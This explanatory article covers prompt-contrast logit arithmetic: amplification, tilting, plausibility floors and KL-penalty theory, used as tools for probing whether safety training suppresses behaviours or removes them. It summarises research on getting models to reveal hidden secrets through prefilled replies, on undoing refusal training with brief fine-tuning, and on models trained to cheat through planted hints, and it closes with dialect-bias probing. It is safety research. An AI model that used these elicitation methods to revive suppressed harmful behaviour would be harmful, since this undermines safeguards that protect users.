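# Prompt-contrast logit arithmetic as a probe of what safety training suppresses

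## What post-training changes, and what it means for a behaviour to be suppressed

Prompt-contrast logit arithmetic is a method for studying language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An experimenter runs one model on the same conversation under two different prompts, then subtracts or adds the two sets of scores that the model gives to possible next words. After developers train an assistant to avoid certain behaviours, tests rarely or never find them, but the behaviours may still be available in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The question is whether this method can show which behaviours safety training has suppressed but left in the weights.

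### From scores to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. If the program draws "all", the probability that the next token is "the" is 0.77.

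Suppose a model had only three possible tokens after "My favourite drink is", with logits of 2 for "tea", 1 for "coffee" and 0 for "water". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of these, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is 2.41 below its logit, so the gap between two tokens is the same on either scale, and a gap of 1 always means that one token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. We can also score a whole sentence easily by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens.

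Suppose further training lowers the logit for "tea" to −6. Its probability falls to about 0.0007, or one draw in 1,500, while the probability of "coffee" rises to 0.73. No finite logit gives a probability of zero, so this kind of training can make a token extremely rare but not impossible.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the first distribution, of the token's log-probability under the first minus its log-probability under the second. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is about 4.2 from the original tea distribution to the retrained one and about 1.1 in the other direction.

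### Base models and chat models

Training starts with text prediction on an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on GPT in which the model received "Translate to French: The small dog" and wrote "The small dog crossed the road."

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model to predict good replies to instructions, including refusals of harmful ones. Preference training uses pairs of replies and makes the better one in each pair more likely. A further stage rewards the model for correct answers on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that instruction tuning works token by token, whereas preference training compares whole replies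 and also includes examples of what to avoid. Safety training can use either instruction tuning or preference training.

Post-training produces a chat model. Lambert prompts a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and a chat model, Tülu 3 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. The base model then continues with text about an Arizona senator, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, while the chat model adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

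A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and tone. It does not change the model's weights, so when the same chat model is run with two system prompts, any difference between the next-token distributions comes from the prompts alone.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes inside a model. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns nearly all its knowledge during text prediction and that alignment mostly teaches it which format and style to use, a view known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Some evidence from inside models supports it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and post-trained models store the same knowledge in similar places, although post-training also adapted the old representations and developed new ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language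 models* (2026) found that the components that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer were already present in the base model, and that post-training roughly doubled the effect of the ten strongest.

Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems teaches base models to write out long chains of reasoning, and they then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of style. He also notes that post-training takes a growing share of the computing budget. His objection is strongest for skills that developers train intensively, and it doesn't establish how much a comparatively light round of safety training changes a model.

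*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes what a model represents from what its answers use. The paper compares how well six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The distinguishing information was easy to find inside the models, but their answers did not use it, and after post-training the answers were on average worse at telling the two apart. Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements about whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered these poorly, although the truth could be read from their internal representations, and post-training corrected the answers. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the models' representations were turned into answers. If safety training works similarly, much of what supported an unwanted behaviour could remain in the model.

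### Tests for suppression and removal

A suppressed behaviour is rare in ordinary use but still available in the weights, whereas a removed behaviour is one the model can no longer produce without relearning it. The two look the same in ordinary use, so telling them apart requires practical tests.

The simplest way to recover a suppressed behaviour is to change the prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. GPT-5.5 had developed a tendency to put goblins into its metaphors, so OpenAI added an instruction against this to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the goblins back. Here the suppression lay entirely in the prompt. When training suppresses a behaviour, there is no instruction to delete, so the experimenter has to search for a prompt under which the behaviour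 returns.

Another test is to sample very many replies. A behaviour with probability p per reply turns up at least once in n replies with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the retrained example, it takes about 4,500 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing "tea". The number of draws must be fixed in advance, because softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, so with unlimited draws every behaviour would count as suppressed. The test also needs a comparison, ideally with a model that never learned the behaviour.

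An experimenter with access to the weights can look for a trace in the activations. At every token position, each of the model's layers computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, and the experimenter can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from it. A positive result shows that the information is present, but not whether the model can act on it. Laubrock's models, for example, represented the authorship of a text without using it in their answers.

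The last test is whether brief retraining brings the behaviour back faster than a model would learn it from scratch. If it does, the behaviour had not been fully removed. The comparison requires a model that was never trained on the relevant material. *DETER* (2026) produces such models, with up to a billion parameters, by filtering medical text out of their training data.

Passing any one of these tests is some evidence of suppression, and the first two are the most direct because they produce the behaviour itself. Removal is harder to establish because the evidence for it is a series of failed attempts to find the behaviour. Research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or abilities, has the same difficulty. *SoK* (2025), a review of that field, concludes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*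 (2026) puts knowledge that training has weakened but not erased in a category between suppression and true forgetting.

Experiments on forgetting suggest that the middle grade is real. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on passages of English and French, then continued on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training. Until about step 100, its internal states still distinguished coherent French from the same tokens in shuffled order, and it recovered its French at once when French text returned to the training data. After that point, its internal states no longer distinguished the two, and French became much harder to relearn.

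In an artificial grammar, where the experimenters could delete individual rules, old representations took orders of magnitude more training steps to erode than unwanted output took to suppress. Luo and colleagues trace this gap to two different forces on the weights. The new data push steadily against the unwanted output, so the weights move a distance proportional to the learning rate (the size of each step) times the number of steps. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression. The old representations face no steady push and erode through random noise in the updates. Noise moves the weights a distance proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps, so halving the rate should quadruple the erosion time. The measured times followed both patterns.

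None of these experiments used preference training or safety training, and in two code-writing models of more realistic size the delay appeared only in some cases. Still, they show a single training process first suppressing a behaviour and then removing it. A developer who stops training once the behaviour stops appearing is therefore likely to have suppressed it without removing it.

### A word the model must not say

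The tests can give different results for the same model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, on a task based on the board game Taboo. They trained each copy to give hints about a different secret word without ever saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. They then tried to recover the words in several ways.

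| Test | Word recovered at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts that another AI crafted to draw it out | 17.5% |
| Starting the reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is", with no earlier conversation | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Reading the five likeliest words from a middle layer | 75% |
| Having a second model guess from the hints | 95% |

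Asking the model alone would suggest that the word was gone, while starting its reply for it would lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether a game had come first. The two highest scores are the least direct evidence, because they show that the word shapes the model's states and hints without requiring the model to say it.

These models are an easy case in one respect, because they needed the word to produce good hints. Training that forbade them to say it therefore also kept it in use, whereas safety training gives a model no such reason to retain what it suppresses. The tests also have no fixed ranking. A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), studied three kinds of secret-keeping model. Starting the model's reply for it was among the most effective techniques for all three, while reading the activations helped less.

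### Four measures of depth

In the broadest sense, alignment is shallow when it changes a model's outputs but leaves most of what produced the old behaviour intact. Researchers have measured this in different ways, which may not agree. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found that some arguments for the superficial alignment hypothesis rest on how few examples it takes to adapt a model, and others on how few parameters or how little prompting. They compared all of these by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance, and found that 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks. Program length is a suitable measure of how easily a model takes on a task, but for a suppressed behaviour, four narrower measures need to be distinguished.

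In one sense, alignment is shallow if it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) computed the KL divergence between aligned models and their base models at each token position of harmful replies. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

The change can also be measured by the number of internal dimensions that carry it. The Taboo models learned both their secret and the ban on saying it through a rank-8 update, so the change to each adjusted weight matrix spans at most eight directions out of thousands. A change that spans few dimensions is not necessarily late or superficial in the network. In two models with a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgments to weights in the early layers.

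Depth can also mean the range of prompts that a change covers. The goblin habit began with a reward that OpenAI applied only under a "Nerdy" personality prompt. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Training under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under others, so the range of prompts that a given suppression covers should be measured.

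The remaining measure is how much retraining it takes to undo the change. Qi and colleagues found that six steps of contrary fine-tuning undid most of the refusal training in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, made resistance to retraining one of their main criteria, and their results show that it does not always increase with depth in tokens. They first trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then compared ways of suppressing the cheating. Their method has the model practise recovering from the middle of a cheating answer, which should extend the suppression further into the reply. On most of their tests, this suppression also lasted longest. On Qwen3-4B, the smaller of two models, the method cut the cheating rate to 1.6%, against 3.9% for ordinary fine-tuning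 on correct answers. After extensive retraining on cheating examples, however, the ordinary fine-tuning suppressed cheating better.

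## How two prompts are contrasted, and what the difference measures

Changing the prompt alone can reveal a suppressed behaviour only if the new prompt makes the behaviour common enough to see. Prompt contrast can make use of smaller effects. At each step of a reply, a program runs the same model twice on the conversation and the reply so far, once with a default prompt and once with a target prompt that asks for the behaviour. It combines the two sets of next-token scores, draws one token from the result and adds it to both runs. This roughly doubles the computation. The two main ways to combine the scores can give nearly opposite results.

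### Amplification and tilting

Amplification starts from the logits under the target prompt and adds a multiple of their difference from the default logits:

next token drawn from softmax(z_s + a(z_s − z_0))

Here z_s and z_0 are the logits under the target and default prompts, respectively, and a is the "system prompt strength", a term from *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". When a = 0, the formula gives ordinary sampling under the target prompt.

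Tilting multiplies probabilities instead, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

probability of y proportional to p(y | x) × p(y | s, x)^b

In this formula, y is a candidate token, x is the conversation and the reply so far, s is the target prompt, and b is the strength. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) uses tilting to search for rare behaviours. Its target run usually also includes a short opening phrase in the spirit of the behaviour, which never appears in the reply. With b = 0, the formula gives ordinary sampling under the default prompt, so the two methods start from opposite prompts.

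Suppose that a reply can begin with only three tokens, and that the target prompt tells the model to love goblins.

| Next token | Default prompt | Goblin prompt | Amplification, a = 1 | Tilting, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.897 |
| Well | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| Goblins | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.936 | 0.013 |

With a = 1, amplification squares each probability under the goblin prompt and divides it by the default probability. This gives weights of 0.1, 1 and 16, which sum to 17.1, so "Goblins" gets a probability of 16/17.1, or about 0.94. Tilting with b = 1 multiplies the two probabilities, giving weights of 0.27, 0.027 and 0.004. These sum to 0.301, so "Goblins" gets a probability of about 0.013.

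"Goblins" is 1/90 as likely as "The" under the default prompt and 4/3 times as likely under the goblin prompt, so the goblin prompt multiplies the odds by 120. Amplification multiplies them by 120 again, from 4/3 to 160. Tilting multiplies the default odds by 4/3, which raises them only from 1/90 to 1/67.5, and it would need a strength of about 16 for "Goblins" to overtake "The". Amplification therefore raises one token relative to another whenever the target prompt does, however slightly, while tilting does so only if the token is the more likely of the two under the target prompt.

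Tilting also sharpens the distribution. If both prompts had the same effect, amplification would change nothing, but tilting with b = 1 would still square every probability and make the likely tokens more likely. Taking the square root of each weight before rescaling undoes this and raises the probability of "Goblins" from 0.013 to 0.085, so the sharpening had hidden most of the goblin prompt's effect.

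In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) recorded logits from a real model that show the same split. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a Frenchman. The logit was 19.27 for "French" and 12.21 for "English". They then added a prompt containing the false statement that the official language of France is English, and the logits became 17.58 and 17.06. A program that always picks the most likely token would still answer "French", but the odds had fallen from about 1,160 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. If both pairs of logits come from the same point in the reply, amplification with a = 1 would make "English" about 400 times as likely as "French", and any a above 0.08 would make "English" the more likely answer. Tilting with b = 1 would leave "French" about 1,900 times as likely as "English".

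### Plausibility floors

Amplification divides by the default probability, so it can promote tokens that are unlikely under both prompts. Suppose a misspelt word has a probability of one in a million under the default prompt and one in a thousand under the goblin prompt. With a = 1, its weight is 1, the same as "Well", so it would be sampled about 5.5% of the time. A plausibility floor prevents this by excluding every token whose probability under a chosen distribution is too low.

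A floor of 0.02 on the default distribution excludes "Goblins" under both methods. Amplification then gives "Well" 0.91 and "The" 0.09, while tilting gives "The" 0.91 and "Well" 0.09. The same floor on the goblin-prompt distribution would exclude none of the three tokens, so the table would not change. The choice of distribution can therefore matter more than the value of the floor.

Skapars and Manino apply their floor to the default distribution, at 0.0001, which "Goblins" would pass. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two models instead of two prompts and applies the floor to the model whose traits are to be amplified. Its floor is also relative. A token must be at least a tenth as likely as the model's top choice, so the minimum probability falls when many continuations are plausible.

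A floor may exclude the tokens that would reveal suppressed behaviour, because training may have made them very rare. In the earlier example about drinks, retraining cut the probability of "tea" to 0.0007, which would pass a floor of 0.0001 but not one of 0.02. There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. When Skapars and Manino removed the floor in a test on Qwen3.5-4B, the behaviour appeared about as strongly as before, while the lowest token probability fell from about 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 115,000. However, the behaviour already scored near the maximum, so removing the floor could hardly have increased it. Brzozowski and colleagues got better results from a 32-billion-parameter model by removing the floor and doubling the strength, but they made both changes at once, so the effect of removing the floor is unclear.

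A floor also applies to each token separately, not to the whole reply. A reply of ten tokens that each just meet a floor of 0.02 has a probability of about one in 100 quadrillion. An experimenter has to score the finished reply under the default prompt alone to find out whether it could plausibly occur in ordinary use.

### The difference as evidence about the prompt

The difference between the two sets of log-probabilities has a simple statistical meaning. Suppose that an observer sees a token and has to guess which of the two prompts the model had. By Bayes' rule,

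odds of the target prompt afterwards = odds beforehand × p(y | s, x) / p(y | x)

In the example, the ratio is 40 for "Goblins", 3.3 for "Well" and 1/3 for "The". If the two prompts are equally likely at first, seeing "Goblins" raises the probability of the goblin prompt to 98%, "Well" raises it to 77%, and "The" lowers it to 25%. The logarithm of the ratio measures the evidence a token gives about which prompt was used, and this evidence adds up over a reply. For tokens drawn under the goblin prompt, the average evidence per token is the KL divergence from the goblin-prompt distribution to the default one, about 1.5 here.

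Amplification multiplies each token's ordinary probability under the target prompt by this ratio raised to the power a, then samples from the result. It favours the tokens that are the strongest evidence of the target prompt, so it can turn an instruction into a caricature. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, told the assistant GPT4All to respond enthusiastically and asked it about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary sampling gave a sober summary, but at a strength equivalent to a = 4, the answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

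Sanchez and colleagues derive their formula from Bayes' rule by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the prompt. Strictly, the rule requires an average over every prompt that might have preceded the text, which running the model with no prompt only approximates. When both prompts are specified, as in the goblin example, the ratio doesn't need this approximation, but its meaning then depends on the default prompt as well as the target.

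Changing the default prompt can alter the result considerably. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a narrow role and amplified the instruction with a = 1. The model accepted 73% of questions within its role when the default was a generic assistant prompt, but 98% when the default described an assistant that answers everything. Opposite instructions also don't have equal and opposite effects. Bi and colleagues found that telling a model to use the supplied text made answers from the text much more likely, while telling it to rely on its memory hardly affected those answers and mainly strengthened the remembered ones.

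All of this evidence is about which prompt was present. "Goblins" would be strong evidence of a pro-goblin prompt in any model that follows instructions, whether or not training had discouraged goblins.

### Single tokens and whole replies

Both formulas combine scores one token at a time, although the experimenter usually cares about whole replies. Combining scores over whole replies can give very different results, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities under these prompts should favour people who are both physicists and authors.

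Tilting the first word takes no account of what comes later, as a simplified version shows. Suppose that under either prompt the first word is "a" with probability 0.6 and "Carl" with probability 0.4, and that "Carl" is always followed by "Sagan". After "a", the physicist prompt gives "scientist" probability 0.9 and "writer" 0.1, and the author prompt gives the reverse. Tilting the first word with b = 1 gives "Carl" a probability of 0.31, because 0.4 squared is less than 0.6 squared. Multiplying the probabilities of complete replies instead gives "Carl Sagan" 0.71, because the two prompts give the same probabilities after "Carl" but very different ones after "a".

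In general, the correct probability of a token under whole-reply tilting includes a factor for how closely the probabilities of everything that could follow it match under the two prompts. Computing this factor exactly requires summing over all possible continuations. Token-by-token tilting leaves it out, so it favours vague openings that are likely under both prompts.

Chan and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2, a small early language model. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways, by multiplying and rescaling probabilities at every token and by multiplying the probabilities of the complete strings. The token-by-token scores gave too much weight to completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". When compared with the probabilities under an explicit prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is", the whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.96.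 The token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is one pair of prompts on a weak model, but the mechanism applies to any model.

Amplification has a similar problem. Amplifying whole replies requires a factor for how strongly the prompts disagree later in the reply. The token-by-token method lacks this factor, so it undervalues neutral openings that lead to distinctive endings. Sanchez and colleagues' derivation leaves out the factor because it treats the sum of the weights at each step as a constant, but that sum was 17.1 in the goblin example and would be 1 at any step where the prompts agreed exactly.

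Sequential Monte Carlo, which Chan and colleagues propose, comes closer to the whole-reply distribution. It builds many partial replies in parallel and weights each one to correct for the difference between the two kinds of product. From time to time it drops replies with low weights and copies those with high ones. Using more partial replies improves the approximation but takes more computation. Dong and colleagues and Skapars and Manino use the simpler token-by-token versions. These can still find examples of a behaviour, but its frequency in the samples is not its frequency in any whole-reply distribution that the experimenter set out to study.

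### Where the arithmetic comes from

Tilting is a case of what Geoffrey Hinton called a product of experts in 1999, which multiplies several distributions together and rescales the result. Any one distribution can rule out an outcome by giving it a probability near zero. Chan and colleagues connect the product to the KL divergence. When the weights sum to one, which removes the sharpening, the product is the distribution with the smallest weighted average KL divergence from itself to the originals.

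*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) introduced self-debiasing, an early method that contrasts two prompts on one model to make unwanted text rarer. The method adds a prompt that encourages the unwanted text, such as "The following text contains a threat", and then penalises any word that becomes more likely as a result. Schick et al. chose to encourage the unwanted text rather than forbid it partly because language models of the time often failed to follow instructions containing "not". On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, their strongest setting cut the average rate of six unwanted attributes in GPT2-XL's output from 39% to 18%, with some loss of general predictive accuracy.

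Self-debiasing subtracts probabilities rather than their logarithms, and the two methods give very different results for rare tokens. When a prompt raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 but the difference is only about 0.001. At the strongest setting Schick and colleagues used, the penalty would reduce such a token's probability by about 10%. Their method works well for words that are already likely, but suppressed behaviour involves tokens that are rare under the default prompt, and logarithms are much more sensitive to changes in those.

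Brzozowski and colleagues trace the amplification formula through several fields whose researchers arrived at it independently. DExperts (2021) used the contrast between an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model to reduce toxic text. Classifier-free guidance (2022) made image generators follow their captions more closely, and Sanchez and colleagues adapted it to language models. Contrastive decoding (2023) compared a strong model with a weak one to improve open-ended writing and introduced the relative plausibility floor. Context-aware decoding (2024) ran one model with and without a supporting document to make its answers follow the document. Model diff amplification, a later variant, contrasts a model after post-training with an earlier version of itself. These methods apply much the same arithmetic to different pairs of distributions, and the choice of pair determines what a difference can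 reveal.

### What a KL penalty leaves in place

Whether a prompt contrast can reveal suppression depends on what training does to the probabilities. For one common type of post-training, there is an exact answer. The developer rewards good replies but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise (average reward) − k × (KL divergence from the chat model to the base model)

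The number k sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such penalties "ubiquitous" in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. The reward can come from human preferences or from automatic checks, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for both.

The solution takes a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. For a fixed prompt, the objective is a sum over replies y of p_chat(y) × [r(y) − k log(p_chat(y)/p_base(y))], where r is the reward. The probabilities must sum to one, so any increase for one reply comes at the expense of others. At the optimum, a tiny increase must be worth the same for every reply, or the developer could still gain by shifting probability between them. Setting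 the derivatives equal gives

r(y) − k log(p_chat(y)/p_base(y)) − k = a constant

and rearranging gives

p_chat(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/k) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as another use of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior belief, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the chat model is the updated belief.

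Suppose the base model mentions goblins in a fifth of its replies, replies without goblins earn a reward 1 higher than replies with them, and k = 0.1. Training divides the odds of a goblin reply by exp(10), or about 22,026. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 88,106, so the probability falls from 0.2 to about 1 in 88,000. A tester would need about 264,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one goblin reply. The result is very sensitive to k. With k = 1, the same reward gap would lower the probability only to 0.084.

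A finite penalty never reduces a reply's probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting distribution gives every option some probability, the optimum does too. Korbak and colleagues describe a target with an infinite penalty, which rules out every text containing a curse.

Softmax already gives every reply a nonzero probability, but the formula also implies that any two replies with the same reward keep the odds they had in the base model. If two goblin jokes earn the same reward and the base model is three times as likely to tell one as the other, so is the chat model, although it almost never tells either. Training has made a whole class of replies less likely without changing the proportions within it, which is a clear theoretical case of suppression without removal.

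*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) rearranges the same formula to recover the reward from the two models as k × log(p_chat(y)/p_base(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relation to train on preferences without a separate reward model. The relation also means that comparing a base model with its chat model under one prompt measures how training changed the relative likelihood of replies under that prompt.

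### What a prompt contrast cancels

A prompt contrast makes a different comparison, between one chat model under a target prompt s and the same model under a default prompt 0. Substituting the optimum into both terms gives

log p_chat(y | s) − log p_chat(y | 0) = [log p_base(y | s) − log p_base(y | 0)] + [r(y, s) − r(y, 0)] / k + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply, so it cancels when the experimenter compares two replies. If training penalised a reply equally under both prompts, r(y, s) equals r(y, 0) and the reward cancels too. The prompt contrast is then the same in the chat model as in the base model.

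To continue the example, suppose that a goblin prompt raises the proportion of goblin replies in the base model from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Model | Goblin reply, default prompt | Goblin reply, goblin prompt | Prompt multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Chat model, penalty under both prompts | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 5,500 | 16 |
| Chat model, penalty under the default prompt only | 1 in 88,000 | 0.8 | 352,000 |

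When the penalty applies under both prompts, the chat model almost stops mentioning goblins, but the contrast stays at 16, its value before training. When the penalty applies only under the default prompt, the contrast is very large. A large contrast does not prove suppression, however, because a base model that responded very strongly to the prompt would produce the same contrast.

Amplification could still bring the goblins back in the model that has the penalty under both prompts. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of goblins by 16, so for whole replies a strength of 3.1 would make the odds even, and a strength of 4 would give goblins in 92% of replies. This would show that the model can produce the behaviour, which is one of the tests for suppression. It wouldn't show whether training made the behaviour rarer, or by how much, because the result depends only on the chat model's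 two distributions, and a model that never had a tendency to produce goblins could have the same distributions.

Tilting would make goblin replies even rarer in this model, because it multiplies by their probability under the goblin prompt, which is already low. The same problem may occur in a real model, Gemma-4-E4B. Skapars and Manino suggest that it resisted tilting for one harmful behaviour because it sometimes refused even under the prompt that asked for that behaviour.

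Isolating the part of the training effect that depends on the prompt takes two prompts and two models:

[log p_chat(y | s) − log p_chat(y | 0)] − [log p_base(y | s) − log p_base(y | 0)] = [r(y, s) − r(y, 0)] / k + a constant

In the table, this means dividing one odds multiplier by another. If the penalty applies under both prompts, the result is 16 divided by 16, or 1, so the training effect does not depend on the prompt. If it applies only under the default prompt, the result is 352,000 divided by 16, or about 22,000, which recovers the factor of exp(10) that training applied. The four-way comparison can't detect a penalty common to both prompts. Detecting one requires comparing the base and chat models under the default prompt, which uses two of the same four numbers.

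The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum under both prompts. Developers train on a limited set of prompts, so the formula may not hold for a goblin prompt that was never among them. The formula also describes only the end point of training. Korbak and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. If k is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model, which according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a model learned earlier. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that when k is low, even a model that reaches the optimum tends to concentrate its probability, so many acceptable replies can become very rare without any penalty aimed at them.

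What the contrast measures also depends on how the model was trained. Some developers measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the base model to the chat model. The optimum is then p_base(y) × k/(c − r(y)), where c depends on the prompt, so an equal penalty no longer cancels exactly. Neither formula describes instruction tuning on examples of refusals, which has no KL-penalty optimum. If the penalty is measured against a model that has already been instruction-tuned, that model replaces the base model in the formulas, and the comparison covers only later training.

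The exact cancellation also holds only for whole replies. The reward depends on how a reply turns out, so training changes a token's probability according to what is likely to follow it. Suppose that in the base model, replies beginning with "Well" go on to mention goblins 10% of the time under the default prompt and 90% of the time under the goblin prompt. A heavy penalty on goblins multiplies the probability of "Well" by about 0.9 under the default prompt and about 0.1 under the goblin prompt, before the probabilities are rescaled. The penalty on each reply is the same under both prompts, but an experimenter comparing next-token scores could wrongly conclude that it was very different. An experimenter can avoid this error by choosing complete replies in advance and adding up their tokens' log-probabilities in all four conditions.

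Published work on logit arithmetic usually makes only part of the comparison. Dong and colleagues argue that post-training strongly pulls models towards the helpful assistant role. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron and correctly answers 1,538 °C. They found that instructions in conflict with the assistant's usual role needed more amplification, which fits their explanation. But they tested only post-trained models, so they could not show how much of the resistance existed before post-training. Skapars and Manino compare several ways of building the second distribution, including using a smaller model and a copy of the target altered to weaken refusal, but they do not use the target's base model. Brzozowski and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with the models they started from, but do not vary the system prompt.

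OpenAI's figures on goblins are close to a four-way comparison because they cover two prompts over the course of training, but they count mentions instead of scoring fixed replies. Mentions rose similarly with and without the "Nerdy" prompt, so the prompt-dependent part of the effect was small. Contrasting the prompts on the final model would have shown that the Nerdy prompt encouraged mentions of goblins, but almost nothing about the training that had made them more common under both prompts.

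## Scoring fixed words under paired inputs

Researchers can also compare two prompts without generating any text. They choose some words in advance, give the model two inputs that differ in one respect, and compare each word's probability under the two inputs. They use the same log-ratio as in amplification. By Bayes' rule, this ratio measures how strongly a word is evidence for one input over the other.

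Scoring works well for words too rare to appear in samples. One run of the model gives a word's exact probability, and a second run shows whether the other input makes the word more likely. But the researcher chooses the words and the inputs, and either choice can produce the result.

### Matched guise probing

Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have played listeners the same message in two languages or dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this "matched guise" technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They put a tweet into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. Each tweet had one version in African American English (AAE) and one in Standardized American English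 (SAE). One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

The score for an adjective x is

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [p(x | AAE version) / p(x | SAE version)]

If "quiet" has a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.001 after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs, nine wordings of the prompt and 37 adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of Americans' ethnic stereotypes that began in 1933. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, a comparison that is less controlled but closer to real use.

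Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models that are now several generations old (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts instead named the speaker's race, the top adjectives for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". They call the associations with dialect covert and the associations with named race overt. Where they could measure agreement with human stereotypes, the covert associations were closest to the stereotypes recorded in 1933.

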